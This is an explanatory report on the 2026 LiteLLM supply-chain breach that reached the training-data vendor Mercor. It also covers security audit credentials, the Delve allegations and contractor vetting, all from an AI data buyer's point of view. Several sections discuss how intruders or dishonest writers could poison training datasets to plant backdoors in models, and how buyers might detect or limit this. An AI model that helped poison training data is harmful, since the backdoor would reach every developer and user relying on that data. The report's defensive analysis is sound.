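A buyer who checks a vendor's data and writers can still overlook the software the vendor runs. In March 2026, attackers tampered with a widely used program and through it reached companies including Mercor, a San Francisco data vendor founded in 2023. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so the breach worried several of the largest AI developers at once.

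### How the attackers reached Mercor

LiteLLM is a free code library that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface. Programmers usually install it from PyPI, the public download site for Python software. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code before each release. Attackers had tampered with Trivy, and the altered scanner could read the passwords LiteLLM used to publish its software.

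The attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and a second soon after. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched a computer for credentials, such as cloud keys and database passwords, and sent them to the attackers.

LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes, which would mean until about 11:19. But according to a timeline in Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, the AI company FutureSearch discovered the attack only at 11:48, after a flaw in the malware crashed its system. LiteLLM itself tells anyone who installed the library before 16:00 that day to check for damage.

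Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected and that outside investigators were looking into the breach (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) breaks the claimed data down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. These figures come from court filings and from the hackers, who have a reason to exaggerate.

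It is also unclear who took the data. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* finds that the evidence points to TeamPCP, the group researchers blame for the LiteLLM attack, despite claims made in Lapsus$'s name. Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP.

### How customers and contractors responded

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. AI developers feared the intruders had learned how the developers choose data, instruct labelers and train their models. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether its datasets had been exposed, and said the breach had not affected its users' data, according to Benzinga's *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Major Breach*.

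Contractors filed the first class action against Mercor in California on 1 April, accusing it of inadequate security. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* reports at least seven such suits, though that summary is machine-written. Some of the claims concern how Mercor monitored its workers, for example by capturing their screens.

The breach does not seem to have slowed Mercor's growth much. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, up 70% from a year earlier, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese article based on reporting by The Information. Meta had still not resumed work with Mercor in July. Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor was in talks with investors that month at a $20 billion valuation, double the figure from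 October 2025. Mercor might have grown faster with Meta, but it could evidently absorb the loss of one very large customer.

In December, the founders of Mercor's competitors Micro1 and Scale AI criticized it for selling training data to Chinese clients, according to Куликова in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian article that cites Forbes. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that it has Chinese clients but said they bring in less than 1% of revenue. He rejected the accusation that Mercor helps them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and wants more clients there, including Chinese developers, according to Osawa in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. A developer may therefore want to check a vendor's other clients as well as its ownership, which is the focus of "Know Your Supplier" checks.

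### Could the intruders have changed the data?

These accounts describe a theft, and none reports that anyone altered training data. That is somewhat reassuring, but Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the hackers' claims, and outsiders cannot inspect its systems.

Whether the intruders could have altered any data depends on what their stolen credentials allowed. Cloud services can grant permission to read files separately from permission to change them, so an intruder with a read-only credential could copy datasets and not change them. But a vendor's programs need to save finished work, so some of its credentials must allow changes. An intruder with one of those could have added sixty lemonade answers to a dataset after its last human review.

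The hackers' behavior is weak evidence against tampering, because extortion requires telling the victim about the break-in, which invites the scrutiny that someone planting a backdoor wants to avoid. However, TeamPCP had announced that it wanted to work with other criminal groups, so several people may have had the same credentials, and one of them could have used them without telling the victim.

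A customer that kept its own copy of a dataset, and has records showing that the copy arrived before 24 March, could rule out tampering with that copy by anyone who entered Mercor's systems through this attack. For later deliveries, signatures from the data's writers would protect the customer better than a hash from Mercor, provided that Mercor didn't hold the writers' keys.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certify

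Business customers often ask technology suppliers for one of two security credentials. One is a SOC 2 report, an American type of audit report in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, such as who can log in and how staff respond to incidents. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on a single date. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), for example, covers the security of one platform at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as of 1 August 2025. A Type 2 report also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months.

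Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity. Iterative's *A Type 2 Independent Service Auditor’s Report* (2024), on a software company, covers security, confidentiality and availability. A data buyer should also want processing integrity, which concerns whether a system handles data completely, accurately and only as authorized. That could cover an intruder's edits, but it would not reveal whether an authorized writer had planted a backdoor. Iterative's report also has separate lists of controls that customers and subcontractors must operate, which a buyer who read only the auditor's opinion could miss.

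ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An outside body certifies that a company has a system for identifying its security risks, deciding what to do about them and reviewing the results. A certified company can still misjudge a risk or fail to follow its own procedures.

Before the attack, LiteLLM had a SOC 2 Type 1 report and an ISO 27001 certificate, and expected a Type 2 report in April 2025, according to its 2025 documentation, *Data Security*.

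Dholakia and Jaff name three weaknesses that contributed to the March attack. LiteLLM ran every step of its release process in one shared environment, made long-lived publishing passwords available there, and had not fixed which version of Trivy it used. A good auditor might well have objected to all three, but neither credential requires the auditor to look for every such weakness. A rule that staff must scan code before release would have looked like a strength, even though the attackers got in through the scanner.

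### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a startup that sells software for obtaining these credentials, and LiteLLM had been a customer. By 19 March 2026, five days before the attack on LiteLLM, an anonymous writer had accused Delve of faking the process (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). The writer claims to work for one of Delve's customers and to have compared notes with other customers.

According to deepdelver, Delve gave customers ready-made evidence of things that had never happened, including minutes of board meetings, which customers could accept with a click. Delve also allegedly wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and audit firms then signed the reports. deepdelver says more than 99% of customers in the previous six months had used the same two audit firms. The article also describes a public web page that listed security measures for deepdelver's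 own company before the company had done any of the work. The list included a penetration test (an attempted break-in by hired specialists) that deepdelver says never took place.

A company can legitimately start from a template policy and edit it until it accurately describes what the company does. The more serious allegation is that nobody independent tested the evidence. Audit rules require the auditor to design the tests, judge the evidence and reach the conclusions, because a company that helps set up controls cannot credibly certify them.

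Delve denies the allegations. According to deepdelver, Delve's leaders "flat-out denied everything" when asked about the leaked audit reports behind many of the claims, and the company blames jealous competitors. Deepdelver is an accuser, so this account may omit Delve's best arguments. No court, regulator or accounting body appears to have ruled on whether the allegations are true. Even if they are true of many customers, only LiteLLM's own audit records could show whether its credentials were unsound.

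The price deepdelver reports would have been a warning sign in any case. Delve first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2, then came down to $6,000 and included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole fee had gone to the penetration testers, they would have earned $30 an hour, with nothing left for the audits. Pollution audits in Gujarat were also too cheap to be genuine. A data buyer can ask what a vendor paid for its audit and how many hours the auditor spent on it.

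deepdelver's company had little reason to complain at the time. It adopted policies that it knew were inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them, and it received the credentials it needed to win customers. As at Ali Enterprises, the organization under review was paying for a pass.

### A second breach after recertification

LiteLLM announced in March that it would renew both credentials with Vanta, another compliance company, and find independent auditors. Dholakia's announcement, *LiteLLM + Vanta*, does not mention Delve. By September, LiteLLM had a new SOC 2 Type 2 report, which it said an independent auditor had validated.

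On 21 October, attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explain that somebody had accidentally put the master key to an internal tool in a public code repository in May. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. An attacker used it on 10 October to get into the tool, where they found a token that gave them control of all of LiteLLM's repositories.

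The malicious version stayed on PyPI for under two hours. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites figures from the security firm Wiz that programmers and automated systems downloaded it about 49,000 times. The attacker was trying stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the version's release. No organization had publicly confirmed a breach from this version by 26 October, and nothing connects it to Mercor.

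The second attack doesn't prove that the new audit was careless. Auditors usually test a sample of a company's records. If LiteLLM had marked 200 keys for cancellation and the auditor had checked 25 at random, the chance of picking the forgotten one would have been 12.5%. The key also belonged to an experimental project, which the audit may not have covered.

LiteLLM had also changed its release rules since the audit. Normally, a special account locked to a physical device in its office had to approve every release. In the week of the attack, LiteLLM relaxed this rule to speed up releases, so that any two engineers could start and approve one. The attacker had tokens from two engineers. An auditor could have correctly confirmed the stricter rule in the summer. Even the stricter rule might not have stopped the attack, because the attacker had enough control to remove it.

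Signatures didn't help either. LiteLLM had begun signing some releases after the March attack so that users could verify them. LiteLLM acknowledges that in October its own system "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The signature correctly showed that the release came from LiteLLM's system, which the attacker controlled.

### Unvetted workers at Scale AI

Besides intruders, contractors whose identities a vendor hasn't properly checked might also alter a dataset. In June 2025, the business magazine Inc. reported on internal Scale AI documents about a project that supplied expert-written data to Google. According to the documents, some contractors submitted gibberish, false information and chatbot-written text from March 2023 to April 2024. Former workers also described weak checks on who was doing the work. Scale AI disputed the story's accuracy and said its safeguards detected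 and removed spam before any data reached customers.

The report describes people who wanted easy money and contains no evidence of deliberate poisoning. Scale AI's filters may well have caught most of the gibberish, which is easy to recognize. But a worker who can get paid for submitting a chatbot's answers under an expert's name could also submit poisoned answers, which would be harder to recognize.

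Clothing brands have a similar problem with unauthorized subcontracting. A factory that has passed inspection sends part of an order to a workshop the brand has never heard of. The brand's audit of the factory may be accurate, but it doesn't cover the workshop. In data work, an approved expert could pass assignments to a relative or rent out the account, and the vendor's records would still list the expert as the author of every answer. This is even harder to notice than subcontracted sewing because the substitute needs only a password rather than sewing machines and delivery trucks.

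A buyer can test for it by choosing writers at random and asking each to explain one of their answers on a video call. If someone else is using 10% of the accounts, and a call always exposes the substitute, 30 calls have a

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

chance of finding at least one. A well-prepared substitute might get through, and a genuine expert who planted a backdoor would pass easily.

Vetting workers also creates a risk, because hackers can steal the personal data it collects. Roughly three-quarters of the data the hackers claimed to have taken from Mercor was video interviews and identity documents, the kind of material a vendor collects when it checks who its workers are. A buyer that demands stricter identity checks should also require the vendor to delete the documents after checking them and keep only a record of the result.

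### What Mercor's customers could have asked

Before the breach, a customer could have asked Mercor how it installed outside software. LiteLLM says the March attack didn't affect users who stayed on an earlier version or ran its official packaged server, which specifies the exact version of each component. A rule against installing any release less than a day old would have blocked both malicious versions, since each was removed within hours. Such a rule would also delay urgent security fixes by a day, so a vendor would need to allow exceptions.

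A customer could also have asked how much harm one stolen credential could do. Credentials that expire within an hour are of little use to a thief the next day. A vendor can also store each customer's data separately and give most programs read-only access. An auditor can verify these measures, which limit the damage from break-ins that nobody foresees.

A list of the software at Mercor would probably have been less useful. It should have included LiteLLM, but it might have left out Trivy, because LiteLLM used Trivy to check its code and did not ship it as part of the library. A search for known problems would not have helped on the morning of the attack either, because the public warning in GitLab's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026) is dated 25 March, a day later.

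Meta could not have learned from an ordinary questionnaire that somebody had stolen LiteLLM's publishing credentials. Meta had a contract with Mercor, which used LiteLLM, which used Trivy. LiteLLM's maintainers apparently didn't know about the theft until the malicious versions were out.

### Several developers with the same vendor

When several AI developers buy from the same vendor, one breach can affect them all. Suppose each vendor has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year, and breaches are independent. The table compares five developers that share one vendor with five that each use a different one.

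| | One shared vendor | Five separate vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of developers affected per year | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance that at least one is affected | 5% | 23% |
| Chance that all five are affected | 5% | About 1 in 3 million |

Sharing a vendor makes developers far more likely to be affected together, though it doesn't raise the average number affected. If the vendor's data carried a backdoor, users who switched from one company's assistant to another's could encounter the same problem. Mercor makes custom datasets, so an intruder might have to poison each customer's data separately, but might be able to do so with one set of credentials. All five developers would also be claiming against the same vendor's assets.

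A large vendor can be safer in other ways, because it can afford a security team that a small one can't, and its customers can share the cost of a thorough audit. But it is also a more valuable target. AI model companies supplied about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, so it would be an obvious place for an intruder to look for their data.

A developer that uses several vendors can buy from the others if one has a breach. Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI sell similar services, so Meta had alternatives when it paused its work with Mercor. But a developer that buys from five vendors is exposed to the staff and systems of all five, and the figures above imply a 23% chance each year that at least one has a breach.

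The vendors' risks aren't really independent, either. The Next Web cites an estimate that LiteLLM is present in 36% of cloud environments, so five vendors with different owners and writers could all install the same malicious update at the same time. A developer that wants to keep one attack from compromising several suppliers has to compare the software they use as well as check that they are separate companies.
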